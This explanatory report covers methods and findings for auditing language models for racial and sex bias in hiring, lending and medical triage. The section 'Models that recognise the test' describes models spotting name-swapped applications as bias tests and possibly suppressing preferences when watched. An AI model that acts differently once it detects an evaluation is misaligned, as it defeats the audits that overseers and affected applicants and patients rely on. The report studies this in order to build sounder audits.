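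Bommasani and colleagues broke down their results by race and sex together. Black women sent 43.84 percent of their applications to positions with adverse impact against them, and Black men 35.43 percent, compared with 25.87 percent for Black applicants as a whole. Not all of the increase for Black women is evidence of hidden harm, because part of it is built into the measure. The measure compares each group's rate with the highest rate among all the groups, and that maximum tends to rise with the number of groups. White men and white women also have lower ratios in this breakdown than white applicants as a whole. The researchers conclude that the disparities within each sex resemble those by race alone.

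Tomar reports a similar problem with software fixes. When a method narrowed the gap by race or by sex by at least one percentage point, results for the combined race-and-sex groups got worse in 69.9 percent of cases. But rerunning an unmodified model under different random conditions met the same criteria 55.0 percent of the time, so an audit that reported only the first figure would greatly exaggerate the harm.

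The number of groups also grows quickly as an audit considers more characteristics. Four racial groups and two sexes make eight groups, and adding two age bands and disability status makes 32. With 390 people in each group, the audit would need almost 12,500 applicants for one job, split evenly across the groups.

Biases can also cancel across characteristics and tasks. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 language models across 177 occupations and found that they favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. A single "demographic bias" score averaging these effects could be near zero even while disabled applicants lost interviews. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), models summarised résumés under different names. Some groups of names were more likely to produce extreme shifts in how the summary described the candidate,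 but the direction varied from model to model, so an average across models would show little.

An auditor can keep positive and negative effects from canceling out by averaging their sizes and ignoring their signs. This average shows that identity affects the model's output, but not whom it helps or hurts.

### Scores that combine many kinds of harm

Benchmarks for general-purpose models combine results from whole fields of use. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models on 12 datasets and combined the results into one score from 0 to 100. Datasets on medicine, law, recruitment and mental health have a weight of 3, because mistakes there can do severe and lasting harm. Those on education, translation and film recommendations have a weight of 2, and those on news summaries and chatbots have a weight of 1.

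HALF score = 100 × sum of (weight × dataset score) ÷ sum of weights

The weights add up to 27, and the one recruitment dataset accounts for 3. For an employer choosing a résumé screener, eight-ninths of the weight is therefore on other kinds of data. Claude 4 came first overall with 60.7, but it scored only 0.28 out of 1 on a dataset of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the second-lowest result. Three small Llama models did best on that dataset, with scores between 0.75 and 0.78, but they predicted the court's findings badly for every group, which leaves little room for a gap between groups.

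The dataset scores are also relative. Mekky and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 1 based on how far its bias was from the average of the eight models, with 0.5 as the average. If all eight models became twice as biased, their scores would stay the same. The raw figures are easier to act on. Stating the candidate's identity (for example, an Arab woman) at the top of an otherwise neutral résumé changed Claude 4's decision to accept or reject in 9.1 percent of cases and the smallest Llama model's decision in 37 percent.

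The combined score also mixes measures of different things. One medical dataset penalizes a model whenever adding a patient's sex and ethnicity changes its accuracy, even if the model becomes more accurate. The other mostly tests whether misleading cues, such as a mention of a recent similar case, cause a wrong diagnosis, and this kind of error has little to do with demographic groups.

The results published by Mekky and colleagues do not support their argument that weighting by harm substantially changes which models look fairest. The column labelled as an unweighted average matches each model's score on a single chatbot test. A true average of the 12 dataset scores gives nearly the same ranking as the weighted score, with two pairs of adjacent models swapped. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a value judgment and invite users to set their own.

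Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, report a risk profile instead. They gave 11 language models 901 socially sensitive prompts, and three AI judges rated each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. The four ratings combine as follows:

combined harm = 1 − (1 − bias) × (1 − unfairness) × (1 − ethical problems) × (1 − unreliability)

An answer rated 0.5 on all four scales scores 0.94, slightly more than the 0.90 for an answer rated 0.9 on one scale and 0 on the rest. The researchers convert these scores to a logarithmic scale, then report the average over all prompts and the average over the worst 5 percent, about 45 prompts. The second average is meant to identify models that are usually harmless but occasionally terrible.

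Abhishek and colleagues state that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in these worst cases, but no pair of models in their results does. Ranking the models by either figure gives the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. The profile's breakdown of risk and its treatment of ties are more useful. Bias accounted for 44 percent of the worst-case risk of one Llama model, while unreliability was the largest component for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their developers would have different problems to fix. The researchers also sort models into tiers, because about a fifth of the pairs were statistically indistinguishable.

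SHARP has no human ratings to check the judges against, and some judges were also among the models tested. Its profile doesn't identify which group an answer harmed, so an applicant or a regulator could not use it to find out who had been wronged.

### Whether bigger disparities are more serious

Both benchmarks rely on their designers' view of what matters. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the public's view instead. The researchers had a language model play characters of different races, genders and political views, with 20 characters per group. Each character chose between two actions in an everyday situation. The atlas contains 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly. The researchers then showed 500 US adults pairs of cases drawn from 306 of these situations and asked which case in each pair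 more urgently needed a review for bias, collecting 8,010 choices in total.

The size of the disparity hardly predicted those choices. Its correlation with priority was 0.04 for race, 0.06 for gender and 0.26 for political views. People gave more weight to cases with higher stakes and to cases where every character in a group did the same thing, which many took as a sign of stereotyping. One participant put a case about meals ahead of one about childcare because "not everyone has children, everyone eats".

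These correlations probably understate the role of size, because the atlas leaves out small, insignificant gaps. Still, an auditor who ranks findings by the size of the gap should not assume that the people affected would rank them the same way.

Voting is not a good substitute, because participants' choices on repeated pairs matched only 52.9 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Some participants dismissed a disparity because it fitted a stereotype they held. In one case, every non-binary character insisted on making their own name tag, and participants ranked that case 276th of 306. Alexander and colleagues recommend keeping dissenting views alongside the ranking and including people from the groups concerned.

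### When a single score is useful

A hospital comparing eight products cannot study every subgroup in every task. A single score lets it draw up a shortlist, write a minimum standard into a contract and check whether an update has made the product worse. Setting the formula in advance also prevents each vendor from advertising whichever result makes its product look best.

Pooling also has a statistical advantage. A small bias that runs in the same direction across hundreds of jobs may be undetectable in any one of them but obvious in the total. Auditors can check whether the direction is the same by looking at the results separately. *BiasLab* (2026) combined results from 12 languages into one score for each of six workplace topics, then looked at each language separately. For every topic, the bias ran in the same direction in all 12 languages, though its size varied, so the average was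 a fair summary of direction. The same check would have exposed the problem in the warehouse example.

People may treat a score meant for comparing products as proof that a product is safe to use. Pymetrics had published aggregate audits showing no measurable bias. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who studied its data, told HR Dive that she had expected its algorithms to be an example of best practice. When a product has been audited, she said, "you tend to take that finding at face value".

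Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to measure adverse impact separately for each position, although New York City's guidance on its audit law appears to let auditors pool data from many employers. For positions with few applicants, a reasonable compromise is to combine similar jobs at the same employer and publish the number of people behind each figure. Bana also suggests that employers regularly let a random sample of applicants past the screening stage and see how they fare, which would help employers estimate the software's false negative rate.

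## Testing hiring models by changing only the applicant's identity

Selection rates alone cannot show whether a tool's decisions depend on applicants' identity or on other differences between them. A correspondence test can, because the auditor submits applications that differ only in a signal of identity, usually a name. If the outcome changes with the name, differences in qualifications cannot be the reason.

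### From fictitious job seekers to language models

Social scientists have run such tests on people for at least fifty years. In the best-known example, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. About 9.7 percent of résumés with distinctively white names got callbacks, compared with 6.5 percent of those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment with 83,000 applications to large US companies found a gap in callback rates of 1.6 percentage points.

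Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the design with 14 language models. They started with invented education and work histories matched to 6,006 real job postings. For each posting, they made four pairs of profiles. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively white in the other. They gave each model one profile at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview.

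Pairs that receive the same answer twice reveal no difference, so the estimate depends on the rest. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named profile gets a "yes", and c the number in which only the Black-named profile does:

gap = (b − c) ÷ number of pairs

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

The second formula is McNemar's test, where a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. For GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443 out of 24,024 pairs. The gap was 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names, and χ² was about 186.

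Testing matched pairs is far more sensitive than comparing separate groups. If a model answers differently in 5.8 percent of pairs, as GPT-3.5 did, an auditor needs roughly 4,500 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-percentage-point gap in selection rates. With two separate groups and selection rates near 50 percent, the auditor would need about 39,000 people in each group. Auditors can also generate as many pairs as their budget allows, so they are less limited by the small group sizes that hamper audits of real applicants.

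The last step is to repeat the runs. Gao and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer every time, but even then a model can give different answers to the same request. *Bias in the Tails* therefore ran every combination of name, résumé and job twice. It used the difference between two runs under the same name as a noise floor and attributed only the variation above it to the name.

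### What a name isolates

The test measures the average effect of changing the name on the model's output, but only for the jobs, résumés and instructions tested. One advantage over a field experiment is that the auditor can submit the same application under two names. A recruiter would notice the duplicate, but a model in a fresh session has no record of the earlier version.

Changing only the name on an application tests how a model responds to that name, which signals more than race. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) acknowledge in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that the names in their own test also carry associations with social class, which the design cannot separate from race, and that some names seem more foreign than others. An applicant whom a model marks down for a working-class name still has a grievance, but the auditor can't assume that the model would also mark down a Black applicant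 called Emily. It would help if auditors used many names per group, including white names with working-class associations, and reported the results by name.

The result of such a test can depend on how it signals the applicant's identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a name, an explicit statement, earlier conversations or dialect, and measured how each signal shifted the model's answers. The shifts for Black and white users had a correlation of 0.98 when the type of signal was the same, but the shifts for the same group had a correlation of only 0.66 across different types of signal. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared more favourable to Black users with some signals and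 less favourable with others.

### Teaching applications in Texas

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used a public records request to obtain the files of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. The files included résumés and recorded interviews. The researchers made eight versions of each file, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns, titles and colleges. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then summarised each candidate's qualifications and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

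The researchers also checked that the models recognized the applicants' intended identities. When they asked the models for each applicant's race and sex, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90 percent of the time in most cases. Without this check, a finding of no difference could mean that the names were too subtle for the models to infer race and sex.

The models generally rated women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates above white ones. The differences were modest, and the chart showing them spans only −0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. With GPT-3.5, the researchers also reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance, and replaced the Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The direction of the differences stayed the same. The published version, *Auditing large language models for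 race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that the differences come from the final stage of training, when developers try to correct biases, but the researchers did not test this.

Comparing selection rates among the original applicants would have been much less informative. If an employer interviewed only candidates rated 5, GPT-3.5 favoured Black and Hispanic applicants over white ones. With a cutoff of 4, it favoured white applicants, and with a cutoff of 3, the groups were about equal. These selection-rate ratios were all imprecise, and they could not show whether the groups were equally qualified.

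A product that deletes names before scoring would pass a name test by design, but it could still penalise people for signs of identity elsewhere in the file. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of identity from the files, the selection ratios barely changed, and models could still infer race and sex from what remained. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested models on 620 résumés that differed only in a section on activities and interests. The models identified the intended ethnic background about 76 percent of the time, and every time when the clues were explicit.

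### A penalty that applied only to Black men

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), later published in *PNAS Nexus*, An, Huang and colleagues generated about 361,000 résumés for invented applicants to 20 entry-level jobs. They drew work experience, education and skills at random from real-world data, then assigned names at random. In samples this large, random assignment makes the groups equally qualified on average, so they did not need to compare pairs of résumés. GPT-3.5 scored each résumé from 0 to 100.

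| Group | Average score, compared with white men | Chance of scoring 80 or more, compared with white men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 points | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 points | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 points | −1.4 percentage points |

A comparison by race alone would not have shown most of this. Black candidates as a whole scored only 0.07 points below white candidates, because the higher scores of Black women offset the lower scores of Black men. The four-fifths rule would not have flagged it either. About 35 percent of all candidates scored 80 or more, and if the rate for white men was the same, the impact ratio for Black men would be 0.96.

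In *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), the researchers report that all five models in their published study gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. They estimate that this could affect about 150,000 Black men in the United States. That figure assumes GPT-3.5's gap and a cutoff of 80 would apply across entry-level hiring, which nobody has shown.

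### Why published audits disagree

Other audits have found different patterns. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) describes a test of three models that ranked résumés. HR Dive reported that, across 550 real résumés, the models favoured white-associated names 85 percent of the time and women's names 11 percent of the time. They never favoured Black men's names over white men's. The percentages show how often the models favoured a group, not by how much.

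Differences between the models tested could explain some of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues found that none of the 13 models newer than GPT-3.5 significantly favoured white names, while nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. Two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations, but GPT-3.5 is the only older model they tested.

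The choice of model can't fully explain why audits disagree either, because results differ even among audits of GPT-3.5. Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured women and minorities. An and colleagues found that it favoured women but penalised Black men, and Gao and colleagues found that it favoured white and male names. The audits may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and they used different jobs, names, résumés and answer formats.

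Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, suspected that earlier audits disagreed because they used different question formats. Of the eight audits Lukk lists, two found favouritism towards women and minorities, four found the opposite and two had mixed results. To test the idea, Lukk wrote 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, and gave them to 14 models under different claimants' names. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Asian claimants scored 0.05 points higher than white ones, and Black claimants 0.09 points higher. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 of a position below white ones, and there was no effect for Black claimants. The effects are small, but an auditor could have reported bias for or against Asian claimants depending on the format.

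### A test across hiring, lending and triage

In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran reported testing whether the same reversal occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They wrote 12 base profiles each for hiring, consumer lending and emergency medical triage, and gave every profile 40 different names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They ran the profiles through five recent models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. Including follow-up experiments, they made 40,726 requests.

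The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed. The 36 planned contrasts compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men, in every combination of three fields and three formats. None was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and the reversal did not appear either.

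The strongest evidence of an effect in hiring was a rating advantage of 0.047 points for Black applicants, about half the size Lukk had found. Its 95 percent interval, from 0.002 to 0.092, narrowly excludes zero, but the result was no longer statistically significant after the correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56 percent of applications, and the gap was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

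Vohra and Ravikiran also traced an apparent racial bias in their own results to the way they had assigned names to applications. Black applicants scored 0.32 standard deviations below white ones under one rewording of the instructions, but the schedule had attached Black names to weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones with white names. A comparison on the same applications estimated the effect of the rewording at −0.01. An auditor who had not checked which applications each group received would have reported serious discrimination.

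### Planted disparities and equivalence bounds

An auditor can check whether a null result only reflects a weak test by planting a disparity of known size in the data and seeing whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four disparities in the triage rankings. The analysis estimated those of 0.50 and 0.25 at 0.48 and 0.19, both clearly different from zero. It estimated those of 0.10 and 0.05 at 0.08 and 0.03, with intervals that included zero, so the test could not reliably detect effects that small. Lukk's ranking effect of 0.067 is between 0.05 and 0.10.

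Planting a disparity of this kind checks the statistics but doesn't show whether the model detected the names. Unlike Gaebler and colleagues, Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure that.

An equivalence test asks a different question from an ordinary significance test. Instead of asking whether the data rule out zero, it asks whether they rule out an effect as large as some margin that the auditor fixed in advance. For the usual version of the test, the auditor calculates

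bound = size of the estimate + 1.645 × standard error

and compares it with the margin. If the bound is smaller, the data are inconsistent with an effect as large as the margin in either direction. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's results.

| Hiring, Black compared with white applicants | Estimate | Bound | Margin | Larger effect ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | +0.047 points | 0.084 | 0.090 | Yes, narrowly |
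| Ranking, original sample | +0.03 positions | 0.174 | 0.067 | No |
| Ranking, enlarged sample | +0.008 positions | 0.052 | 0.067 | Yes |

The original ranking test was inconclusive. The researchers then collected 3,000 more rankings, which reduced the standard error to 0.027 and the bound to 0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 = 0.052. They disclose that they decided to do this after seeing the first estimate, which makes the result somewhat weaker evidence than a test planned from the start. Another weakness is that the ranking margin comes from Lukk's result for Asian claimants, while the test concerns Black applicants.

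A model can still be unfair even if a test produces a well-bounded null result. The ranking tests in lending and triage could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so a penalty of the size Lukk found could exist there. The study used 12 synthetic profiles per field, signaled identity only through names, and did not test any employer's product. Small effects can also add up, and the interval for yes-or-no decisions still allows for 50 fewer shortlisted people among every 10,000 Black applicants.

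### Models that recognise the test

Models usually recognize a set of four applications that differ only in the applicant's name as a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. The models identified such sets as a test of fairness or bias every time when choosing from five options, and 89 percent of the time when answering in their own words.

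The models also ranked the four applicants equally every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they called those sets bias tests just as often. The models may suppress a preference when they detect a test, or equal ranks may simply be the right answer for otherwise identical applications. The study cannot separate these explanations because identical content and a recognisable test always occurred together.

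Lukk found similar behaviour when models divided money. Given $10,000 to split among requests that differed only in the claimant's race, the median model split it equally every time. Lukk then disguised the comparison by varying the stories as well as the names, balancing them so that no group had better stories overall. Equal splits fell to 2 percent, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Some of the rise may be noise, because an average of absolute gaps grows when amounts vary more, even without bias.

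Vohra and Ravikiran similarly disguised their rankings by mixing applications of different quality. The models then mentioned a bias test in only 2 percent of the descriptions they wrote in their own words. When the researchers offered the five options, the models chose a bias test 70 percent of the time. They chose it 74 percent of the time for sets with no demographic contrast, so the multiple-choice format evidently prompted that answer.

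### List order, ties and repeated runs

In the disguised rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 of a position, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two could be due to chance, so list order mattered about as much as identity, not clearly more.

When a model must choose between two candidates, their order can matter far more than their gender. *Fragile preferences* reports that GPT-4o-mini chose women 54.8 percent of the time, but chose the candidate in its preferred position in 92.8 percent of comparisons between a man and a woman. The preferred position varies by model, so auditors cannot apply a standard correction and have to test each pair in both orders.

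Forbidding ties can create an apparent disparity as well. When Chen and Xiao forced their models to choose, they calculated a selection ratio of 0.39 against a comparison group with Anglo backgrounds, which would normally suggest severe adverse impact. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94 percent of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious, which is reasonable as a judgment about the models' preferences. But if an employer's software must rank applicants, the way a model breaks ties affects those applicants. An auditor of such software should test the forced ranking and report the results as a property of the product.

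Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) compared six formats in *Can AI Judge You?*, a November audit of whether hiring models are ready for use. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and ran each one 20 times through four models. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two chose it less than half the time when it came first.

The answer format also determined whether a model reacted to qualifications. Removing three required qualifications lowered the average score Nemotron-3-Ultra gave on a 0–100 scale in all 14 jobs, but it changed the shortlisting rate in only two. A yes-or-no test that misses the loss of three required qualifications could easily miss the effect of a name.

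Roy and colleagues then tested names and concluded that there was little or no bias on average. In their appendix's comparisons between groups of names common in the United States, three models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. For one surgeon's résumé, it gave a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. An employer using that model would need to know about these differences, even if the average across models showed little or no bias.

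Scores for individual names could differ even without a pattern across groups. For one IT job, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same résumé a score of 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Roy and colleagues picked such examples after seeing the results, and among so many names some large gaps will arise by chance. Scoring the résumé repeatedly under each name would show whether the gap persists. If it doesn't, the model is erratic rather than biased, but the applicant could still lose an interview because of the lower score.

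### What a defensible test includes

An auditor should test several formats, starting with those the employer actually uses. If recruiters see a ranked list, testing yes-or-no answers would reveal little about what happens to applicants. The auditor should also collect scores, even when the product shows only a decision, because they can reveal a gap between groups that has not yet changed any decisions. Where the model compares applicants, the auditor should vary their order so that every group appears equally often in every position.

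The test also needs a planted control, preferably in both the results and the résumés. Planting a known disparity in the results shows whether the statistical analysis can detect one. Planting a known difference in the résumés, such as the missing qualifications in the Indian study, shows whether the model responds to any changes in that format. Asking the model in a separate session to identify the applicant's race or sex shows whether the names conveyed those traits.

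Realistic materials matter because models may behave differently when they detect a test, and because bias can depend on details that a bare prompt omits. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive wording in a job advertisement led models to favour non-white candidates, while wording about cultural fit led them to penalise those candidates. The employer's own advertisements and past applications, with personal details removed, are therefore a better starting point than a dozen invented profiles. Auditors can supplement pairs that differ only in identity with comparisons disguised to look less like a test, but they then have to confirm that the applications assigned to each group are of equal quality.

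Finally, the report should state the smallest disparity that the test could reliably detect, in units that readers can convert into a number of people affected. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from an earlier study because they wanted to check its findings. An employer's auditor should base the margin on harm instead. If a company screens 100,000 Black applicants a year, a test that can detect only gaps of two percentage points or more could miss a disparity that denies almost 2,000 of them an interview.

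## Auditing medical models when identity can be clinically relevant

A name test works in hiring because an applicant's name has no bearing on whether they can do the job. In medicine, a patient's sex, age or ancestry should sometimes change the advice. So an auditor of a medical model can't assume that different advice for two patients is bias, or that identical advice is fair.

Suppose a 28-year-old arrives at an emergency department with lower abdominal pain. If the patient is a woman who could be pregnant, she needs a pregnancy test, because a pregnancy outside the womb can cause this pain and can kill her. A model that suggested the same tests for her as for a man would put her in danger by treating them equally.

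*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) includes the case of a 45-year-old with a broken thigh bone. A doctor has no reason to think the fracture hurts less because of the patient's race. If a model recommended a strong opioid for a white man and a mild painkiller for a Black man with the same injury, the difference would be unwarranted.

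An auditor has to decide in advance which answers should change with the patient's identity, then look for both unjustified differences and missing ones. Most published audits look only for unjustified differences. For example, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a list of terms to remove sex-specific cases before swapping patients' genders. The list includes "pregnancy" and "ovary", but also "ultrasound" and "thyroid", so it would remove a man who needs a gallbladder ultrasound. It wouldeep a 28-year-old woman with abdominal pain who might be pregnant, if her notes did not yet mention pregnancy.

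Identity can also justify a difference in a model's output, but a smaller one than the model produces. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, tested GPT-4 on writing teaching cases, suggesting diagnoses, planning treatment and assessing patients. When asked for a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common among Black Americans, GPT-4 described a Black patient 97 percent of the time, according to *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*. If a disease is three times as common in a group as in everyone else, and that group makes up 14 percent of the population, it accounts for about a third of cases. To account for 97 percent, its rate would have to be about 200 times as high as everyone else's. A student who learned from such cases might not consider sarcoidosis when a white patient has it.

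### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

In April 2025, Omar, Soffer and colleagues published a much larger test in *Nature Medicine*, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. They presented 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic, with 32 patient backgrounds each, changing labels for race, gender, sexuality, income and housing but not the clinical details. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an account from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, nine models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on how urgently to see the patient, which tests to order, how to treat the patient and whether to assess their mental health.

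Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models more often directed patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health evaluation. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental-health assessments about six to seven times as often as clinical need indicated. They recommended CT and MRI scans significantly more often for patients with high incomes, while often recommending basic tests or none for those with low or middle incomes. The main differences remained after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

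Omar and colleagues used two baselines: each model's own answer to the same case without an identity label, and a standard derived from physicians. The two answer different questions:

effect of the label = model's rate with the label − model's rate without it

excess over physicians = model's rate with the label ÷ physicians' rate

Suppose physicians would refer 5 of 100 patients for a mental-health assessment. A model refers 10 when the cases have no label and 30 when they describe the patient as gay. The label adds 20 referrals, tripling the model's rate. The resulting rate is six times the physicians', but the label accounts for only part of that excess, because the model refers twice as many patients as physicians would even without it.

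The published figure of six to seven times is relative to clinical need, so it may include some general over-referral. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* restates it as a comparison with "other groups", which would attribute the whole excess to the label. The unlabelled case isn't fully neutral either, because a model may assume a typical patient when the case doesn't specify an identity.

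Healthcare also differs from hiring in that no outcome is always favourable. An applicant nearly always wants the interview, but either too much or too little care can harm a patient. A needless psychiatric referral, for instance, can affect how later doctors see the patient. Medical audits should therefore report undertreatment and overtreatment separately. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) does this for children in emergency care by separating changes that make a case look less urgent from those that make it look more urgent.

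### What audits found in 2026

Later audits have found mixed results. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested models on triage, where staff rate each patient from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). Young and Matthews built 9,346 pairs of cases from a Boston hospital's records and changed the patient's gender and first name within each pair. They left out obstetric cases and did not pair 22 other sex-specific cases.

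All five models often gave the two versions different ratings, from 9.9 percent of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8 percent for Nemotron-3-Super. The direction of these differences matters more for fairness than their frequency. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as it did the man, and Gemini-3-Flash did so 1.34 times as often. Nemotron's ratio was 0.92, so its changes disadvantaged men and women almost equally. That looks more like general instability than bias against one sex, although a patient who waits too long may be harmed either way.

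In a November 2026 audit of pain treatment, the same researchers, Young and Matthews, found almost no bias. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model with particular settings, such as whether it reasons step by step. All 24 configurations assessed six cases that the researchers had drafted with a language model, and 17 of them also assessed 50 cases written by a clinician. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, either by stating them or by changing the patient's name, and compared each patient with a white man who had the same condition.

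None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction across the whole study. For the clinician-written cases, the data ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on the 0–10 pain scale in 237 of 238 comparisons. Six differences were significant after a less strict correction within each model, and all six meant higher pain ratings or more frequent opioid offers for Black patients.

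The results for opioids are less conclusive. In 229 of 238 comparisons, the researchers could rule out a gap of ten percentage points in how often the models offered an opioid, but they could rule out a five-point gap in only 170. A five-point gap would affect 50 of every 1,000 patients. The audit also covered mostly small or older models from the leading US companies, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so it provides little evidence about their strongest current systems.

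Young and Matthews also measured how often the models changed their answers when the case stayed the same. Ministral 3, a small French model, gave different answers about a strong opioid in 17.1 percent of pairs of runs on an identical case. When the stated race or sex also changed, the figure was 18.8 percent. An auditor who reported only the second figure would have attributed a difference that was mostly noise to identity.

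The way auditors write the cases can also hide or create a bias. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated it in 61 to 100 percent of their answers. An audit based on those cases would have found no bias because the models were not assessing pain. In the main test, Gemma 3 seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than white men's. The gap appeared mostly in comparisons with Greg Baker, one of the two names used for white men, and nearly vanished with the other, Todd Walsh.

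Vohra and Ravikiran likewise found no significant effect of names on triage. These null results conflict with Omar and colleagues less than they seem to, because many of the effects in the 2025 study involved income, housing or sexuality, which the pain audit did not vary. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues that found harmful changes when the notes mentioned homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history, but not when race, language or insurance changed. The tasks also differ, and a model could rate pain evenly but still order fewer scans for poor patients. Newer training may also have reduced the bias, but no study has given old and new models the same cases with all of these labels.

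Some recent audits do find effects. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports a "90% bias rate" for ChatGPT-4o when the researchers altered demographic labels in real hospital case reports. The figure comes from a test of relative decisions, and the researchers warn that it does not directly predict clinical errors. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that models became less accurate when patients told their stories in their own words, even though the stories did not mention race or income. An audit that changes only names or labels would miss this problem.

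### When past care is the yardstick

An auditor needs a standard of correct care to judge whether a difference is warranted. Hospital records are a flawed source for that standard because they show what doctors did, and doctors have treated groups unequally. In their review of earlier research, Young and Matthews note that in one group of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45 percent of women received an opioid, compared with 56 percent of men. A model that reproduced those decisions would look accurate when tested against those records.

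The best-known example concerns an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that the algorithm predicted each patient's future healthcare costs and treated them as a measure of need. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. The study calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

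Suppose two patients have equally severe heart failure. One sees specialists regularly and receives care that costs $10,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments and receives care that costs $7,000. A model that ranks need by predicted cost will rank the second patient as less in need of help, even if it predicts both costs perfectly. An auditor who checks its accuracy by comparing predicted with actual costs will find no error.

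*EQUITRIAGE* shows a similar problem with language models in triage. When Young and Matthews compared DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings with hospital admissions, the model was almost equally well calibrated for men and women, with a gap of 0.013. Yet it rated women as less urgent more than twice as often as otherwise identical men. Both results can be true because calibration and paired tests measure different things. Doctors also decide whom to admit, and if they admit too few women, a model that underrates women's needs can look well calibrated.

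Outcomes such as death or organ failure are better measures because they depend less on a doctor's judgement. They still depend on treatment, since a patient whose condition the model underestimated may recover if a nurse notices the mistake. Pain has no objective marker, so the case for treating the two fractures equally rests on there being no medical reason to treat them differently.

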